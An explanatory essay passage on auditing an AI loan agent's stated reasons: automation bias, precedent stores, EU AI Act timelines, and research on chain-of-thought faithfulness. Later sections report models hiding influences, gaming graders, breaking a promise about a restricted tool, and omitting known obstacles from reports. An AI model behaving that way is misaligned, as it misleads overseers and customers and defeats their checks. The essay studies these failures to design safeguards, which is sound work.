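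That assumes she reads each one properly. After dozens of false alarms she may start approving by habit, as doctors in Riyadh may have done when they overrode 95% of their drug warnings. People are also worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools among other objects in pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

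Suppose the officer notices only half of the 14 real errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the 98 right decisions, which is about five. The bank then has the six errors the checker missed, the seven she missed and the five she added. That makes 18, hardly better than the 20 it would have had without checking.

A bank can find out whether this is happening by slipping in a few decisions it knows are wrong, as airports do with fake images of weapons to test their X-ray screeners. It can also ask the officer to write down her own decision and main reason before she sees the agent's. That takes longer, but it makes her judge the case before she has a proposal to approve by habit.

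The six errors that the checker missed will tend to be the ones with convincing reasons, so a second checker with the same records might well miss them too. Using the same model as both agent and checker could make this worse. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models. Almost half the effects had largely disappeared, but models acting as judges favored their own output more strongly than before. The bank should probably choose a checker from a different developer. It should also have officers read some decisions that nobody flagged, though reading 100 of the 888 would give them only about an even chance of finding any of the six errors.

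An agent may not have based its decision on the reason it gives, although all of this depends on that reason being worth checking. A checker that compares reasons with precedents mainly tests whether the stated reason is sound.

### How a store of reasons goes bad

A precedent can become misleading when circumstances change. Suppose insurers stop covering floods in the bakery's district. The officer's record would still describe the flood as a single event that is now over, and agents would keep finding it. Forrester warns that if nobody maintains a store, agents will learn from stale precedents. The bank could link each record to the policies and assumptions it relies on, so that a change to any of them flags the affected records for review. It should mark old records as superseded and keep them, as software teams do with architecture decision records, because an investigator may later need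 to know what the agent had read.

Some precedents are wrong from the start. If the officer counted the insurer's payout as sales when she approved the bakery's loan, an agent that follows her reasoning could repeat the mistake in hundreds of applications, whereas an officer's mistake normally affects only her own loans.

Experts also often disagree. When the researchers in *TASTE* first scored proposals alone, they agreed on which of two was better 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions that followed and sorted the causes of disagreement. More careful reading or better information might fix about a third of these causes: one researcher had misread the proposal (17%) or did not know of earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%). But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and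 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

Discussion did not increase the researchers' overall agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after. Only the scores they gave with strong confidence after discussion showed clear agreement, at 68%. A bank that wants reliable precedents should therefore not assume that a meeting will produce a consensus, and should ask officers how sure they are. The architects in Tang's survey seldom recorded this.

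Suppose one officer always wants a guarantor after a flood and another never does. Averaging their records would produce a policy that neither of them holds. But if both stay in the store, the agent can cite whichever one supports its proposal. Even if only one record in 20 supports a doubtful reason, an agent that reads 50 records at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The checker should therefore run its own search and report the precedents against a proposal as well as those for it. The bank can look at past repayments if the officers disagree about how often flooded businesses recover, but a manager has to settle disagreements about how much risk to take.

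The store can also fill with the agent's own reasons. Suppose the store starts with 1,000 records by officers, and the agent then handles 1,000 loans a month. Officers accept most of its drafts with one click, and the bank files each under the name of the officer who clicked. After a year, 12,000 of the 13,000 records, or 92%, contain reasons that the agent drafted. If the agent retrieves ten precedents for its next loan, about nine will contain its own reasons, so the checker will report that the proposal agrees with long-standing practice.

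To prevent this, the bank should record who drafted each reason separately from who approved it, and keep any changes the officer made. The intensive care unit could have done this because its software logged the origin of every character. Only reasons officers wrote themselves should count as evidence of how they decide. The bank also needs officers to write some reasons for ordinary loans. If they write reasons only when they override the agent, the store will contain mostly exceptions, and an agent that learns from it could treat exceptions as the rule.

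### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*. This category would probably cover the bakery's loan if the owner borrowed in her own name, but not if a company borrowed. The developer of a high-risk system must design it to log events automatically (Article 12). The developer and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), though banks can keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

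Under Article 14, the developer must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The bank must give the job of overseeing the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

The logging rules do not require logs to include reasons. A log showing only that the agent opened the bakery's file, retrieved three records and recommended approval could well comply. The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also short for a loan. If the bakery defaulted in the tenth month, a bank that kept its logs only that long could already have deleted the record of how its agent assessed the application.

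None of these duties applies to lending agents yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

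Other parts of the Act are already in force. Its first bans on some uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. They include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, followed on 2 December.

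Lawyers differ on what the delay means. National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a general pause in regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has mainly gained time. Either way, a bank that builds a store of reasons now will choose its format before it has seen how regulators enforce these rules.

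Older laws already require some reasons. European data protection law lets people contest many fully automated credit decisions and ask for a person to review them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given rejected credit applicants a right to specific reasons since the 1970s. But lenders do not have to explain an approval, so a bank that built its store of reasons from these explanations would have no record of why it approved the bakery.

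## What happens when an AI is rewarded for its stated reasons

So far the bank's checker has only sorted the agent's proposals and sent the doubtful ones to a credit officer. The bank could also use the checker's scores to train the agent. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many responses, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. This would be easy to set up because the bank already has a rubric based on its officers' reasons and a model that applies it. But the agent would learn whatever raises its score, including both better reasons and rationale gaming.

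### How much a high score tells the bank

Suppose a rationale's score is q + p. Here q is its quality, meaning how sound the reasons are, and p is its persuasiveness, meaning everything else that earns points, such as a confident tone or a phrase officers often use. If q and p are independent and roughly normal (most rationales are close to the average and few are far from it), then:

expected quality above average = score above average × var(q) / (var(q) + var(p))

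The variance (var) measures how much something differs from one rationale to the next. If quality has a variance of 1 and persuasiveness a variance of 4, the fraction is 1/5. A rationale that scores 5 points above average will then, on average, be 1 point above average in quality and 4 points above average in persuasiveness.

Suppose the agent writes 100 rationales for the launderette's loan, and the bank rewards only the one with the highest score. The winner will typically score about 5.6 points above average, but its quality will be only 1.1 points above average. A grader that measured quality directly would have picked a rationale whose quality was 2.5 points above average. The reward favours persuasiveness four times as strongly as quality, and training repeats this step thousands of times. A loan file supports a limited number of good reasons, so later gains in score may come mostly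 from the wording.

Quality and persuasiveness may not be independent either. Writing "I can't tell whether the customers will come back" could improve a rationale but lower its score. With these variances, if the correlation between quality and persuasiveness is below −0.5, a higher score predicts lower quality. In any case, the score doesn't reward faithfulness.

Training on the officers' notes can make the problem worse. A model that learns to reproduce thousands of notes learns which facts matter to officers, but it also learns what an acceptable reason sounds like, such as recovered sales for an approval or too little collateral for a refusal. If the bank derived its rubric from the same notes, the agent has already learned to write what the rubric rewards.

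The bank can test for this by having the agent write one rationale for approving the launderette's loan and another for rejecting it. If the checker gives both about 80%, the bank can learn very little from the score about which decision is right.

### Testing whether a model's reasons are faithful

Researchers test a model's faithfulness much as the bank might test an officer's, by changing a fact in the input. If the answer changes, they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions that fact. They usually look at the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer.

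In a common version of the test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model chose C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that tested models this way. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

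Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases where a model switched to the answer in a written hint, its chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
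| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. But Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for what counted as an acknowledgement was probably looser, and the model may have changed.

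The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which began with a search for telltale phrases, gave a higher overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. Many chains of thought evidently mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

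A rough keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. An answer is usually a short summary, so leaving out the hint is not necessarily an attempt to hide it. But a bank that kept only its agent's final note would discard the more informative text.

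In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the bank's situation. They gave seven models 2,500 invented loan applications and changed one attribute at a time. When they varied a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

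In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debts as too serious in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A supervisor who read either rationale alone could easily find it sound. Participants in Norton's hiring studies similarly exaggerated whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

Five of the seven models also slightly favoured women, usually without saying so. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to reduce the number of unmentioned influences, since one model trained this way had as many as a similar model without that training.

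Larger models may be better at explaining themselves, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.87), and their explanations overlapped more with human rationales. Young, however, found almost no relationship between model size and how often models acknowledged hints. Both results could be right, because identifying what would change a decision is a different ability from volunteering what did change it.

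The overlap with human rationales somewhat supports comparing an agent's reasons with experts' reasons. However, the study only measured the overlap. If the bank had rewarded the agent for agreeing with officers, that agreement would be weaker evidence that the agent's stated reasons were faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might lead a model to notice a real argument for B, which then produces the answer. This objection is like the philosopher's defence of the shopper who chose the last pair of stockings. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to investigate it by rerunning a model from different points in its reasoning to find which sentences shift the answer. The objection may be fair to the model, but the bank still needs to know that a sentence about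 religion changed the decision.

### Reasons and actions in agents

An agent also acts between its first thought and its final answer, so researchers can check whether its actions follow from what it has written. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that search for information before answering a question. They were good at recognising useless search results but seldom acted on that judgement. After calling five results in a row useless, the best model stopped searching and answered on only 6% of questions, and most models did so on no more than 0.4%. The models were fairly small, but the result suggests that an agent that writes "these statements tell me nothing new" may keep reading them.

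Other evidence suggests that the reasoning text does affect what agents do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers edited what an agent had written while navigating a simple grid, and the edits strongly changed which action it preferred. The text can therefore influence an action without fully explaining what produced it.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a kind of removal test, withholding the evidence that should have decided whether an agent acted. The agents sometimes acted anyway. They responded more when the person making the request contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was missing. A bank could try this by removing the sales figures from the launderette's file. If the agent still approves the loan and gives "sales have recovered" as its reason, the bank has found a false reason without asking an expert to judge it.

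### Learning what the grader wants

None of these tests shows how reward changes a model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They asked whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to reward. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so watching what the model does normally can't show which it is following.

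The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two are swapped. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, calls the difference in the two copies' behaviour the *grader gap*. A large gap means the model's behaviour depends heavily on what it believes the grader rewards.

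In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before the researchers gave it any documents, so the first set of documents did not make it dishonest. The experiment shows that the model would mostly keep its promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly preferred the opposite.

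Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, even on neutral matters such as loop style, though the size of the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the preference between them changed much less during training.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that another group had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A model trained to cheat less thoroughly changed far less.

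The experiments used one company's model without its usual safety training, and they measured actions, not written rationales. But the same tendency would be a serious problem for a bank that rewarded its agent for the reasons it gave. An agent that had learned to satisfy its grader would give the officers' reasons whenever it expected the grader to look for them, so a high score would not show whether the agent had used those reasons to make its decision.

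### Obstacles left out of reports

An agent can also mislead its supervisor by leaving something out, such as the fact that it could not open a bank statement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

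These were known obstacles, so the models probably hadn't just overlooked them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", but an omission doesn't prove intent to deceive. Rewarding reports that look finished could teach a model to leave out obstacles, but this finding doesn't show that this happened.

A bank could guard against such omissions by telling its agent to list every document it failed to open. The bank could then compare the list with the system's log, which would record an error if the agent had tried and failed to open the March statements. There is no such record of an officer's unspoken worry about a hotel contract. Even for the agent, the instruction would catch only the kinds of omission that someone at the bank had thought of.

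### Ways to keep the reasons informative

Rewarding or penalising a model for what its reasoning text contains can make that text less informative about how the model decides. One response is to reward only the outcome. This reduces the model's incentive to give convincing reasons, and the text may remain useful to supervisors even if it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be highly informative for monitoring despite being unfaithful.

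Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't make it faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that rewarding outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When the training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Loan outcomes also arrive late, and refused applicants have none.

The bank could instead grade reasons by testing whether the agent's decisions follow from them. If the agent writes that it rejected the launderette because sales were only half their old level, the bank can show it a copy of the file with sales fully recovered and award points if its decision changes as the reason implies. Suppose this reduced the variance of persuasiveness in the earlier calculation from 4 to 1. The highest-scoring of 100 rationales would then be about 1.8 points above average in quality, compared with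 1.1 before.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea directly. The researchers insert a neutral phrase or a user's opinion into a prompt and observe whether the model's decision changes. They then train the model so that the influences it mentions match the ones that changed its answer. A model might learn to report only the kind of influence used in its training, so they also test each model on the other kind. A bank would need to do the same, for example by training with altered sales figures and testing with altered customer histories.

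A third safeguard is to keep some expert records only for audits. The bank could set aside 200 of its officers' records and never use them for training, for the rubric or as precedents. If the agent's reasons matched the officers' 85% of the time on loans it had learned from but only 60% of the time on the reserved ones, the first figure would overstate how well the agent does on new loans. The reserved records would lose their value if the bank kept adjusting the agent until it did well on them, because the bank would then be selecting for the audit score too. The bank also couldn't tell from these records whether the agent's reasons were faithful, so it should include altered files in the audit.

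There is little direct evidence on how well reserved expert records detect gaming, but a bank can test an audit by planting a fault. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants in 40 cases, and their method found 34 of the biases. In another 40 cases, they had the model state its bias openly, and the method correctly reported none as hidden. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models during training as well as after release.

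### How this differs from gaming by people

An officer may cite cash flow because the committee likes it, and an agent may cite it because its grader rewards it. Both leave much the same record. The officer has a motive, such as fear of blame or loyalty to a schoolmate, but an agent doesn't need one. If confident rationales earn more points, training makes them more likely, even if the model never represents the grader. Promises to officers about their jobs or pay therefore have no obvious equivalent for an agent, though leaving its reasoning ungraded is a little like keeping an officer's notes out of her appraisal.

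An agent that games its reward could also do more damage than a person, because it can affect every loan the bank makes. Tetlock found that some people return to their own views when their audience leaves, but training changes the model itself, so the change remains when nobody is grading.

But the agent is much easier to test, because it can review each file with no memory of the others. The bank could give it 2,500 pairs of applications in an afternoon. If the bank can train the model itself, it could also train two copies to hold opposite beliefs about what the checker rewards and see whether their lending changes.
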